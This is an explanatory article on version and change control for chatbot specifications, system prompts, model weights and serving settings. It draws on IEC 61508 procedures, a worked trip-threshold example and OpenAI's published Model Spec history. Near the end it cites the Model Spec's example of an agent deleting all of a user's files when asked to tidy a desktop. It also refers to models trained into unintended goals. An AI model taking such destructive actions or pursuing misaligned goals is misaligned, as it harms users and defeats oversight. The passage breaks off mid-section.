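# Change control and configuration management for model specifications, system prompts and model versions

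## What has to be controlled: specifications, prompts, weights and settings

Configuration management is the engineering practice of keeping an exact record of what a system consists of and controlling changes to it. Engineers developed it for aircraft, weapons and spacecraft, and software engineers later adopted it. NASA's systems engineering handbook describes it as a way of keeping a product consistent with its documentation, and repeats an industry standard's warning that poor configuration management can lead to the release of incorrect, ineffective or unsafe products. Change control is the procedure within configuration management by which people request, analyse, approve, test, release and record a change.

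The same discipline can apply to a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, although its parts are harder to see than those of a spacecraft. The chatbot runs on a language model, a program that generates text piece by piece using patterns it learned in training. Its answers depend on a written specification of the behaviour its developer wants, the weights that training produced, a system prompt placed before the conversation, and the settings the developer uses to run it. Developers change all four, often without changing the product's name. A user who notices that the answers have become shorter or more flattering usually cannot tell from the answers alone which of the four has changed.

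### Four items and how each one changes

A model specification is a developer's written statement of how its models should behave, such as whose instructions prevail in a conflict or what the model should refuse. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Only the developer can change the text. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that any employee may propose an edit and that a group drawn from several departments approves the final wording. Edits are easy to trace because versions are dated. The 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has its own web address.

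The edit doesn't affect the chatbot until the developer trains a model on it or copies the instruction into a prompt. OpenAI describes the document as "an interface, not an implementation", written mainly for people, and acknowledges that training may lag behind updates to it. The company usually aims to describe behaviour zero to three months ahead. When training has produced behaviour that conflicts with the document, OpenAI may change either the behaviour or the document, so the date of an edit is weak evidence of when, or whether, behaviour changed.

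Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that a model uses to turn an input into an output. A large model has billions of them. If a model runs only on the developer's machines, only the developer can change its weights. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model, which means training a private version further on their own examples. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's list of retirements, gives January 2027 as the date its fine-tuning service closes to new jobs. Changing weights is slow because the developer has to train, test and roll out the result. The best record of a change is a new dated model name, but consumer products often lack one. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a May 2026 update to the style of GPT-5.5 Instant, which kept its name. The entry does not specify whether OpenAI changed the weights, the prompt or both.

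The system prompt is text that an operator, the company running a product, places before the user's messages to direct the model. The model processes it as part of the input, so an edit takes effect as soon as the new text is in place, without any training. Anthropic's *System prompts* describes one that opens every conversation in the Claude apps, supplying current information and encouraging habits such as discussing topics factually. Anthropic's edits to it do not affect businesses whose software calls the model through the API (application programming interface). Those businesses write their own prompts. Anyone with write access to a system prompt can change what the public sees, as unauthorised edits to the prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok did in 2025.

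The record of a prompt edit depends on the operator. OpenAI labelled a change on 22 January 2026 as a system prompt update that made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by default, but the entry does not include the new wording. For API customers, OpenAI introduced stored prompts with optional version numbers in June 2025. It has since scheduled their shutdown for 30 November 2026 and advises customers to move the text into their own application code. After that date, customers will have a history of these prompts only if they keep it themselves.

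Suppose a developer wants its chatbot to stop ending every answer with an offer of further help. If staff add this to the specification, nothing changes until a later round of training. If training works as intended, the habit then disappears from every product that uses the new weights, and reversing the decision means retraining or going back to the older model. If staff instead add the same sentence to the app's system prompt, the change takes effect that day, in that app alone, and they can reverse it by deleting the sentence. A specification change leaves weeks or months for testing before it can affect anyone, whereas a prompt change affects users as soon as it is deployed, so any testing has to happen first.

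Serving configuration covers the settings around the weights, including routing (which model receives a given message), how long a reasoning model works before it answers, sampling (how randomly the model picks each next word), and filters on inputs and outputs. The developer controls most of these, but users and API customers can choose some, such as the level of reasoning effort. Changes to these settings are easy to miss. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it was using a router to send sensitive parts of conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to particular models, so a person who had selected one model could receive some replies from another.

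Thinking time is a clearer example of a setting changed by mistake. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened thinking time for the Standard and Light settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. The same update unintentionally shortened it for the Extended setting, which people choose when they want more thorough work. The model's name stayed the same after this update and after OpenAI restored the Extended setting on 4 February. OpenAI described these changes in a release note that day.

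Default settings can also change between model versions. According to OpenAI's API *Changelog*, GPT-5.1 defaults to a reasoning setting of "none", whereas GPT-5 defaulted to "medium". A customer who relied on the default and switched from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 would therefore change both the model and its reasoning setting.

### The vocabulary of change control

A configuration item is any artefact that people place under version control because changing it can alter the system. All four parts of a chatbot qualify, though the serving configuration is better treated as several items, since parts such as the router and the content filter can change independently. A baseline is an approved set of versions of these items that people use to judge later changes. A chatbot's baseline has to specify the model, prompt and settings together, because a prompt that passed its tests with one model may fail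 them with the next.

Impact analysis means working out, before making a change, what it could affect and what will need rechecking. The Missouri Office of Administration, drawing on guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), places it before testing and approval, and all three before implementation. CSF Tools' *Configuration Management*, a copy of NIST control text, requires reviewers to approve or reject a proposal "with explicit consideration for security impacts". For the thinking-time change of January 2026, the analysis would have included asking whether a new value for Standard and Light could also affect Extended.

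NASA classifies changes as major or minor by their consequences, not by the number of words or lines altered. A change is major if it affects, among other things, safety, cost or the baseline specification. Classifying by consequences matters for prompts because one added sentence can apply to every conversation in a product.

Re-verification means repeating the checks that a change may have invalidated. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that on 25 September 2026 the company fixed an image-encoding fault that had degraded how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna interpreted pictures, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. Both models had reached the API three days earlier, so anyone who tested them on images before the fix had measured a faulty configuration. After a smaller image-encoder fix to GPT-5.4 in March 2026, OpenAI told customers they didn't need to act, although it expected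 some results to improve. A customer whose thresholds depended on the old results would still have had reason to test again.

A regression test is a test rerun after a change to find behaviour that has become worse. The operator of a clinic's telephone assistant, for example, might keep two hundred recorded questions with approved answers and run them against every new model or prompt. Rollback means restoring an earlier approved version after a faulty change. In June 2025 OpenAI rolled back a version of its o4-mini model, less than a week after deploying it, after automated monitoring detected a rise in content flags. That version was meant to improve the length of responses. Rollback works only if the earlier version still exists and people know which one it was, and NASA lists access to previous versions as one of the purposes of version control. Restoring an old specification would not,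 by itself, help users.

These activities belong to four classical tasks: identification, change control, status accounting and audit. NASA counts planning as a fifth, and SEBoK's *Configuration Management*, from a reference work on systems engineering, adds release management. Identification means choosing which items to control and giving each version a unique name, for example by putting the release date in a model's name. The other tasks depend on identification, as NASA points out by quoting a US military handbook, because nobody can approve, report or check a change to something that has no settled name.

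Change control means deciding on proposed changes. NASA does this through a board whose members can commit the teams they represent. OpenAI has a looser version, in which several departments approve edits to the Model Spec. Status accounting means recording and reporting which versions exist and what has happened to each proposed change. For example, in its API changelog entry for 3 February 2026, OpenAI recorded that GPT-5.2 now ran about 40 percent faster and that its weights were unchanged. NASA's status accounting also covers proposals from the day someone makes them, including those still awaiting a decision, which public changelogs usually leave out.

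An audit checks the product against its requirements and its records. Some audits test function. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), for example, presents tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec. OpenAI cautions that part of the apparent improvement over time comes from judging older models by newer rules, which is a baseline problem. Other audits compare the running system with the approved configuration. Comparing the live value of the Extended thinking setting with the intended one would have exposed the January error without testing the model's answers.

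### Snapshots and aliases

A snapshot is a fixed, dated version of a model that customers can call by name. An alias is a name that the developer can redirect from one snapshot to another. According to OpenAI's reference page for *gpt-realtime-mini*, a small voice model, snapshots let customers "lock in a specific version of the model". OpenAI has used both snapshots and aliases for this model.

OpenAI released gpt-realtime-mini on 6 October 2025 and a second snapshot, gpt-realtime-mini-2025-12-15, on 15 December. The short name gpt-realtime-mini kept pointing to the October version until 13 January 2026, when OpenAI redirected it to the December snapshot and told customers they could keep the earlier behaviour by calling gpt-realtime-mini-2025-10-06. Software that used the short name instead of the October name changed models that day without any edit by its owner.

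In May 2026 a company that runs telephone agents in Romania described the difference on OpenAI's developer forum, in a thread titled *Realtime regression in non-English production voice agents*. It had validated the October snapshot and found that the model behind the short name produced worse Romanian and invented facts that were not in the business data it was given. In one test, the newer model's reply to a patient mentioned a neurology department the clinic did not have. This is one customer's account. The company offered transcripts but did not post them, and nobody in the thread independently confirmed the finding. The account still shows what a regression looks like to an operator with a baseline for comparison.

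OpenAI announced the October snapshot's retirement on 22 April 2026 and shut it down on 23 July. By then the recommended replacement was a newer model, gpt-realtime-2.1-mini, released only 17 days before the shutdown. The short name and the December snapshot are due to be shut down on 20 January 2027. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests against both models before they switch, which amounts to a regression test that the customer pays for. A snapshot therefore lets the customer postpone a change of model and choose its date, within limits that the developer sets.

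OpenAI calls chat-latest a snapshot, but it is an alias in the sense used here, because OpenAI regularly redirects the name to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses. The company recommends other models for production work. Even a dated name does not specify the whole configuration. OpenAI's changelog lists faster serving for GPT-5.2 and image fixes for GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Sol without new snapshot names.

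### A record for one answer

NASA warns that reconstructing a past analysis "becomes virtually impossible" if the version of the analysis tool was not documented. The table below lists what an investigator would need to reconstruct a single chatbot answer. Every entry is invented. "Operator" means the company running a clinic's telephone assistant, and "developer" means the company that trained the model.

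| Item | Illustrative entry (invented) | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer under investigation | Call 88213, 14 May 2026, 10:42: caller hears that the clinic opens on Sundays | Operator |
| Name called | larkspur-mini (an alias) | Operator |
| Snapshot behind the name | larkspur-mini-2026-03-02 | Developer |
| Specification used in training | Larkspur Behaviour Specification, 9 January 2026 | Developer |
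| System prompt | clinic-phone, version 41, approved 6 May 2026 | Operator |
| Reasoning setting | Low | Operator |
| Sampling | Temperature 0.7, random seed 5519 | Operator and developer |
| Routing | Rules version 12, call not diverted | Developer |
| Filters | Input filter 3.2, output filter 3.4 | Developer |
| Serving software | Build of 11 May 2026, audio encoder 7 | Developer |
| Data and tools | Opening-hours database of 13 May 2026, booking tool 2.0 | Operator |
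| Conversation | Full text of the call so far, no stored memory | Operator |

Unlike the other entries, the specification is not needed to rerun the call, because any influence it had is already in the weights. A reviewer does need it to judge whether the answer departed from the behaviour the developer intended. The prompt and the database matter most for finding the cause in this case. If the database listed Sunday hours by mistake, the model repeated an error in the operator's data.

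An operator could complete about half of this record from its own logs, but it depends on the developer for the rest. The operator's share can shrink with a new model. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not accept custom temperature values, so an operator using it could not choose the temperature shown in the table.

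## What safety standards require when a requirement changes

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system acting correctly when something goes wrong, for example by closing a valve before a vessel bursts. The general standard for it is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and several industries have adapted it to their own equipment. Part 1 contains a modification procedure for the whole system, and Part 3 one for its software. In a draft of Part 3, IEC (1997) notes that software cannot be maintained in the way hardware is, because "it is always modified". Replacing a worn relay with an identical one restores the old system, but correcting even one line of code produces a new one, so the procedure applies however short the correction is.

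The order of the steps has not changed since that draft. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a checklist for assessing software against the 2010 edition, covers them under the same clause numbers.

### From request to record

A change begins with a written request, which an authorized person must approve. The request describes the proposed change, the reasons for it and the hazards it may affect. IEC's examples of reasons include a fault, a new law, a change in how people use the equipment and a change to the safety requirements. Rewriting a requirement therefore follows the same procedure as repairing a defect.

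Approval of the request permits only the next step, the impact analysis. The 1997 draft of Part 1 requires this analysis to examine hazards and risks closely enough to decide how much earlier work the team must repeat (IEC, 1997). The analysts must also consider other changes under way and whether the equipment will be safe during and after the work. exida's *So What's an Impact Analysis?* suggests asking which product versions and safety-critical modules the change affects, whether customers need to know, and which tests have to change. Permission to carry out the change depends on the findings. ABB's *Should Functional Safety impact assessments be undertaken when changing a SIS?*, which covers safety systems in industrial plants, adds that a second competent person, independent of the first, should review and approve the report.

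If the change affects safety, the team returns to an earlier phase of the safety lifecycle, which runs from the first concept through hazard analysis, requirements, design, coding and testing to operation and disposal. exida advises finding the earliest phase that the change affects. The team then repeats every phase after it. For example, the team returns to coding to fix a typing error in the code, but to the requirements document to add a new requirement, even if the resulting code edit is just as short.

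Repeating the phases means verifying and validating again. Verification checks the output of each phase against its inputs, such as code against its design, while validation checks the finished system against its safety requirements. IEC warns teams not to assume that the test procedures from the original installation still suit the changed system, so they have to review the tests before relying on the results.

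Finally, the team updates a chronological log that refers to the request, the impact analysis, the new test results and every document the change affected. For software, The 61508 Association (2023) expects the configuration management system to keep master copies of the code, data and documentation for as long as the released version is in operation. IEC also asks for an independent assessor, who must be more independent of the project the more harm a failure could do. One person from outside the work is enough if the worst outcome is a minor injury, but the draft highly recommends a separate organisation if very many people could die.

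### How much to check again

IEC 61508 varies the amount of repeated work by safety integrity level (SIL), a rating from 1 to 4 of how reliably a safety function must work. A function that rarely has to act may fail on up to one demand in ten at SIL 1, but on fewer than one in ten thousand at SIL 4. The 1997 draft of Part 3 gives these recommendations for modifications:

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
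|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact analysis | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Re-verify the changed module | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Re-verify affected modules | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Revalidate the complete system | No recommendation | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
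| Software configuration management | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Data recording and analysis | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |

"Highly recommended" is close to an obligation. A team that omits such a technique should record its reasons and agree them with the assessor. Only the ratings for retesting affected modules and the complete system differ between levels. At SIL 1, a team can limit retesting to the module it changed and, if it follows the weaker recommendation, the modules that depend on it. From SIL 3 upwards, it is expected to retest everything, even if it is confident that the change was local.

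Later material gives more weight to traceability and regression testing. The University of Edinburgh's *IEC 61508 Techniques* (2024), a lecture on Part 7 of the standard, describes forward traceability from the safety requirements to the modification plan, which shows whether the plan addresses each requirement. Backward traceability starts from the plan and checks that every planned change has a justification. The 61508 Association's checklist lists regression testing alongside re-verification and revalidation. IEC's (2026) summary of the third edition of Part 3 lists new requirements on regression testing and a new table that collects the traceability requirements. Voting on that edition closes on 13 November 2026.

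### Cars, aircraft and medical devices

ISO 26262 for road vehicles, DO-178C for airborne software and IEC 62304 for medical device software share the outline of IEC 61508. Each requires a team to give every version a unique identity, control and assess changes, repeat the affected checks and keep a record that connects these steps. Myklebust, Stålhane and colleagues report in *Change Impact Analysis as required by safety standards, what to do?* that most standards for safety-critical systems have the same requirements for impact analysis. They also find that IEC 61508 and several others give no guidance on how to carry out or document the analysis, which leaves newcomers "totally in the dark". They say inadequate impact analysis reports have delayed some products by months or even years and kept others from approval.

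The standards differ more in how they organise control. Part 8 of ISO 26262 treats configuration management and change management as separate processes. The standard's vocabulary also distinguishes a change from a modification, which engineers often treat as the same thing. As Myklebust and colleagues quote it, a change happens to an item during its life, while a modification creates a new item from an existing one. In those terms, an operator who edits the prompt of a running assistant makes a change, and a developer who trains a new snapshot from an old one makes a modification. The EU's AI Act makes a similar legal distinction with its term "substantial modification".

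Section 7 of DO-178C defines two control categories and assigns each record to one based on the type of record and how serious a failure of the software would be. Control category 1 covers records such as source code, which need baselines, problem reports and a formal review of each change. Control category 2 covers records such as test results, which need identification and protection against unauthorised alteration but no formal change review. A developer applying this to a chatbot would have to choose a category for the system prompt, which is more like source code than test results because editing it directly affects users.

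IEC 62304 has specific requirements for software that the manufacturer obtained from someone else and cannot vouch for. The manufacturer must record the software's title, its maker and an identifier for the exact version, and must have a procedure for handling the supplier's upgrades, patches and withdrawals. A company that builds a telephone assistant on another firm's language model faces the same problem, and an alias such as gpt-realtime-mini would not meet the requirement to identify the exact version.

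### A changed trip threshold

A pressure protection system shows how the procedure works in practice. The plant in this example and all its numbers are invented. In the process industries, the procedure applies to plants through the sector standard IEC 61511. Clause 17 of the standard's second edition covers modification, as IEC (2020) explains in a guide to that edition.

A reaction vessel normally runs at 10 bar and can withstand 16 bar. If its feed control fails open, the pressure rises by 0.5 bar per second and reaches 16 bar after 12 seconds. Engineers call this interval the process safety time, the period between a failure and the hazardous event if the safety function does not act. A separate protection system trips at 12 bar and closes a shut-off valve. Its sensor and logic take 1 second and the valve takes 4, so the system needs 5 seconds to respond.

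The vessel keeps tripping needlessly during start-up, when the pressure briefly reaches 12 bar. The operations manager asks to raise the trip threshold to 13 bar and names vessel rupture as the hazard the change may affect. The safety manager authorises the request, and two engineers begin the impact analysis.

The engineers trace the 12 bar pressure threshold through the system. It appears in the safety requirements, in a parameter table in the software, on the operators' display, in the operating manual and in the annual test, which simulates 12.1 bar and checks that the system trips. A healthy system would now fail that test, so the test has to change too. A temperature trip runs on the same processor but never reads the pressure threshold, so the engineers record it as unaffected.

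They also look for other work on the vessel and find that the maintenance department plans to fit a new shut-off valve, which takes 5.5 seconds to close. With that valve the protection system would need 6.5 seconds. The engineers calculate the margin for each combination:

| | Trip at 12 bar | Trip at 13 bar |
|---|---|---|
| Time from failure to trip | 4 s | 6 s |
| Time left before 16 bar | 8 s | 6 s |
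| Margin with the present valve | 3 s | 1 s |
| Margin with the planned valve | 1.5 s | −0.5 s |

The plant could make either change alone without reaching 16 bar. If it made both, the valve would finish closing half a second too late. Two departments reviewing separately could each have approved their own proposal, which is why IEC's draft requires analysts to consider concurrent modifications. The reviewer approves the new threshold on condition that any replacement valve closes within 4 seconds.

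The software edit is a single number, but the work returns to the requirements phase because a requirement has changed. The team revises the requirement, updates the parameter and checks that it is protected. Part 3 calls for verification that modifiable parameters are protected against unreasonable values, unauthorised changes and corruption, so the system should reject a value of 130 bar and any entry from someone without permission. For this SIL 2 function, the team re-verifies the parameter table and the modules that read it, then simulates 12.9 and 13.0 bar to confirm that only the higher value causes a trip. On site, the team measures the full response time, which is still 5 seconds.

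The team does not retest the logic of the temperature trip. At SIL 2, revalidating the complete system is recommended but not highly recommended, and the engineers can cite the trace showing that this trip does not use the changed value. An independent assessor reviews the file. The safety manager closes the record once it contains the request, the analysis with the valve condition, the old and new software versions, the test results and the revised documents.

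### Why the procedure fits a language model poorly

The engineers saved work because they could list what the change did not affect. Such a list depends on boundaries between modules and on a trace from each requirement to the code that implements it. Myklebust and colleagues put traceability information and documentation first among the things an impact analysis needs, and warn that without them the analysis becomes extremely difficult and costly.

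Suppose a developer decides that its model should answer certain questions about medicine doses that it used to refuse. In the specification this is a threshold change, much like the one from 12 to 13 bar, but the model has no parameter table in which to enter it. The developer instead trains the model on new examples, which adjusts weights that also help produce answers about pets, poisons in detective novels and recreational drugs. Nobody can confirm by reading the weights that the answers about pets are unaffected. The developer can still trace the clause in the specification to the training examples and to tests of dose questions, but it cannot trace the change to other behaviour that depends on the same weights, which an engineer would want to check.

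Sculley and colleagues at Google argued in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that "changing anything changes everything" in a machine learning model. If a model makes predictions from many input signals and the values of one shift, training may alter the weight the model gives to all the others. Adding or removing a signal can have the same effect. They argued that this also applies to training settings and the choice of data, so nobody can improve one part of such a model in isolation.

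The paper predates today's chatbots, but its argument also applies to them, and in one respect more strongly: a language model uses a single set of weights for every task, so there are even fewer places to separate one part from another. Editing a prompt doesn't change the weights, but a sentence about doses can still affect a reply about opening hours.

A change to a trained model could affect any of its behaviours, but only experiments can show how large or frequent the effects are. The slogan therefore overstates the case if it is read as a forecast. Ordinary settings have hidden connections too, as OpenAI's accidental cut to the Extended thinking time showed. Because a change to a trained model could affect any behaviour, a developer cannot skip a test on the ground that the change did not reach the behaviour in question, which is how the plant's engineers justified not testing the temperature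 trip.

When nobody can confine the effects of a change, IEC 61508 calls for revalidating the complete system. This is hard to do for a language model, even though a computer can run thousands of test questions overnight and no plant has to stop. Part 3 requires validation tests to show that the software meets all its safety requirements and performs no unintended functions. A pressure trip has one input that matters and a few dozen relevant conditions, but people can type anything into a chatbot, so a passing test suite covers only the questions the testers thought of.

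Some parts of a chatbot do have boundaries. If the clinic from the earlier examples corrects Sunday's hours in its database, an engineer can trace which lookups read that entry. An engineer can also trace the effects of changing an output filter that runs as separate software, as long as the format of the text passing through it stays the same. An operator can therefore use the classical procedure for the database, the tools and the filters, but has to retest broadly after changes to the prompt or the model. Sculley and colleagues suggested creating more separation by training models independently and combining their results. They also suggested watching for shifts in a model's predictions as they occur.

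### What the AI standards say

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI, accepts much of this criticism. Its text, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduced unchanged as *IS/ISO/IEC TR 5469* (2024), lists "non-separability of particular system behaviour", limited test coverage and the lack of a specification written in advance among the problems of verifying AI systems. The introduction warns that continuous improvement of a model undermines the evidence for its safety, because the model's behaviour moves progressively away from what engineers tested. Updating a model every few weeks creates the same problem in steps, because each update opens a new gap between the tested version and the running one.

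One of the report's remedies is a supervision function, a separate component that keeps the system's behaviour within safe limits. The clinic could use ordinary software to compare any opening time the model is about to give with the database, and block the answer if the two differ. The safety claim would then rest on this check, whose code the clinic can verify by conventional means, so a new model would not invalidate it. This approach works when a simple rule can recognise a bad output, but it helps less when a model has become too flattering or has started to give poor advice in well-formed sentences.

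TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing functional safety standards are adequate for class I. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. No sufficient set of methods is known for class III. A large language model used directly for a safety function would be hard to place outside class III today. Nemko Digital's *ISO/IEC TR 5469* notes that the report offers guidance and imposes no requirements.

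Its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, is unfinished. The comment period for the committee draft of Part 3, which contains worked examples, ended on 11 April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project record. BSI, the British standards body, has published a draft of Part 1 of the next edition of IEC 61508. The draft covers class II software only in combination with TS 22440. A note in it allows a SIL for hardware that runs an algorithm of any class, so the processor running a language model could have a rating that doesn't cover the model's answers.

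The car industry's own document, ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024), addresses how to apply the ISO 26262 series to AI systems in road vehicles, so it inherits a change process that assumes engineers can identify the parts a change affects. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, puts less weight on a prescribed sequence of steps. Its central requirement is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether the claims in the argument still hold once the product is in service.

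### Keeping a safety case current

A safety case goes out of date when the system it covers changes. In most industries, engineers write the safety case before deployment, and later revisions are rare, manual and expensive. Cârlan and colleagues argue in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that this process is too slow for advanced AI models, whose abilities and surroundings keep changing. They propose a management system that links the claims in a safety case to the current state of the model and to indicators of the kind UL 4600 recommends. Software checks the links and flags claims that need attention, and people revise the argument. The paper demonstrates the idea on a template for a safety case about a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

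IEC 61508 has engineers predict the effects of a change and then choose their tests. This approach partly reverses that order, because engineers can start with a measurement that has changed and work back to the claims it weakens. That suits a model in which nobody can confine the effects of a change in advance. However, some faults will reach users before an indicator detects them, and indicators cover only what someone decided to measure. Cârlan and colleagues accept that the first version of the argument must still be right where the possible harm is severe.

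Myklebust and colleagues propose keeping more of the prediction by doing one impact analysis before a project starts and a smaller one each time the developers take up a new task, usually within a cycle of a few weeks. Their method concerns conventional software, but the schedule would suit a company that edits its prompt every week. Each edit would get its own short analysis, and the notes together would form the record for an assessor.

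Either approach depends on knowing which version is running. If a developer changes the model behind the clinic's assistant without changing the model's name or telling customers, the clinic's safety case will still be based on tests of a model the assistant no longer uses.

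## Published version histories of model specifications

A specification is easier to publish than a model's weights or serving configuration, because its developer wrote it for people to read. If the developer also keeps old versions public, outsiders can see what changed and when. OpenAI publishes a dated history of its Model Spec, but this is only part of a full change control record.

### OpenAI's releases

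OpenAI published the first Model Spec in May 2024. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) announced the second version. With that version, OpenAI put the source text in a public repository on GitHub, a site that stores files with a record of their edits. It also gave up its copyright, so anyone may copy or adapt the text. The company planned to publish new versions there regularly but told readers not to expect a blog post about each one. The repository's changelog briefly lists the changes in each release, and OpenAI's website keeps earlier versions under their dates.

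| Release | Main change |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | First version. Ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers, users and tools |
| 12 February 2025 | Major revision. Aims to cover every reason for refusing a request, and adds a commitment to intellectual freedom |
| 11 April 2025 | Wording changes, including "misalignment" as a cause of wrong goals |
| 12 September 2025 | Creates a "root" level above all others, and adds rules for models that take actions |
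| 27 October 2025 | Extends self-harm guidance to delusions and mania, and discourages emotional reliance on the model |
| 18 December 2025 | Adds principles for users aged 13 to 17 |
| 18 August 2026 | Clarifies rules on teenagers and false premises, and adds a section on the model's capabilities and limits |
| 29 October 2026 | Reorganises the text around five values, adds guidance on human oversight, and removes most style rules |

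These releases came about six weeks to nine months apart. OpenAI described most of the later ones in its ChatGPT release notes, and described the principles for teenagers in a separate post, *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025).

The archive helps readers find changes too small for an announcement. In the February 2025 text, OpenAI said a model might pursue the wrong objective because it misunderstood the task or because a third party misled it. In the April text, OpenAI added one word, "misalignment", before those two causes, meaning that training may have left the model with goals its developer did not intend. Unlike a misunderstanding, which a clearer request can prevent, such a goal is present before the conversation starts.

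That hazard list changed again in October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, compared the two versions and found that OpenAI had replaced "misaligned goals" and "execution errors" with a single category for failures that originate with the model, and had given manipulation by third parties its own category. He would have kept the first two separate. Engineers would have a practical reason to agree, since checking whether a model has the wrong goal takes different tests from checking whether it makes mistakes in carrying out the right one.

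### How a proposal becomes a change

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it approves changes to its model specification. Any employee may propose an edit, and a group from several departments approves the result. According to OpenAI, dozens of people have written parts of the specification, and reviewers come from research, engineering, product, safety, policy, legal, communications and other teams. The company involves so many people because, it argues, nobody can keep all of a model's behaviours, its training and the consequences of both in mind at once. Proposals usually come from public feedback, problems that staff notice during development and testing, changes in the company's safety policies, or new products or abilities that the existing rules don't cover.

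OpenAI's description covers the request and the approval in IEC 61508, but not the impact analysis between them. OpenAI describes only a final approval, does not identify which roles must agree, and mentions no counterpart to the independent assessor. The reviewers may well analyse the effects of each edit, but OpenAI does not explain how they do it or what they record.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports an August 2025 survey on how a model should behave when the best answer is a matter of opinion. It covered about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of whom lived in the United States. The participants did not read the Model Spec. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible replies to each, and explained the ranking.

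To compare these preferences with the specification, OpenAI gave the same replies to a reasoning model and instructed it to rank them according to the Model Spec. The model's rankings agreed with the participants' about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and most disagreements involved political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 percent figure measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that a different model might rank the replies differently, and that this one had already learned from human preference data, which probably influenced how it applied the rules.

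The researchers then turned the disagreements into change requests in two ways. In the automated method, a reasoning model proposed new wording, tested it, and kept the proposals that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other method, a researcher read the participants' explanations and drafted proposals, and a model checked whether the explanations supported the proposals. This second method was slower and would be hard to extend to many more people, but it picked up subtler points. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to respond to an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed.

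OpenAI sorted the proposals into clarifications, where the existing principle already supported what people wanted, and changes of principle. It was less willing to accept proposals that would alter rules with higher authority. This resembles NASA's practice of classifying changes by their consequences, since higher-authority rules affect more conversations and users have less room to override them.

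The internal review considered changes to products and behaviour that were already under way, and risks that the survey could not reveal. For example, many participants wanted political answers tailored to them. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mille persone hanno valutato la moralità di OpenIA* (2025) reports that OpenAI rejected the idea because it could allow large-scale manipulation or ideological profiling of users. OpenAI postponed a request for erotic content for consenting adults, which it did not consider incompatible with its position, until it had studied the safety questions. In the political case, the public can see the request, the hazard that reviewers connected with it and the decision. This comes closer to an impact analysis than anything in the list of releases. The account of the review also records proposals that OpenAI rejected or deferred.

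The new version came out 16 days after the survey report, and OpenAI credits the public input for several of its improvements. The company did not show participants the final wording, so nobody checked whether the edits matched what they had meant. It published the survey data on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, so other researchers can repeat the process of turning preferences into proposals.

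### Anthropic and other developers

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in 2023 and a new one in January 2026. Anyone can compare the two texts, but the comparison doesn't show when the company changed its mind about a particular rule.

The company has also experimented with public input. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) starts from the premise that developers should not be the only people who decide how a language model behaves. It describes a process of choosing a population to consult, collecting principles from its members, and training and evaluating a model on the result. OpenAI's survey used participants' reactions to finished answers to propose edits to an existing document. Asking people for principles gives them more influence over the wording, though someone still has to decide which contributions become rules.

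CNA, the Singapore news outlet, compared OpenAI's October 2026 reorganisation around values with Anthropic's approach. Mowshowitz disagrees in one respect. He describes the Model Spec as a set of duties and rules of action and Claude's constitution as a document about character and virtue, and thinks the difference has grown. If he is right, the two documents also need different kinds of change control. An engineer can trace a rule about deleting files to a test of that behaviour, but an edit to a passage about good character could affect any answer, so it would be harder to list the tests to repeat.

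Neither comparison covers who approves Anthropic's edits or how the company records smaller ones, so they don't show whether Anthropic's procedure is stricter or looser than OpenAI's. Google, Meta and xAI have no known comparable public history of a behaviour specification. xAI publishes system prompts for Grok, but these are a separate configuration item from a behaviour specification.

### Working through the side-effects change

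One line in the October 2026 changelog, as quoted by Mowshowitz, reads "Makes 'Control and communicate side effects' a user-level principle". The rule was previously at root level. This change is a good test of how much of an impact analysis an outsider can do from the published record.

OpenAI introduced the Model Spec's rule on side effects in September 2025, as its models moved from conversation to tasks such as managing files and sending email. A side effect is a consequence that goes beyond what the user asked for. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a user asks a model to clean up a computer desktop and it deletes all the files. Under the rule, the model should minimise irreversible actions and disclose them, choose steps it can undo, and cause as little disruption as possible. By March 2026, OpenAI described the rule as a list of considerations that the model should balance against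 finishing the task quickly and well.

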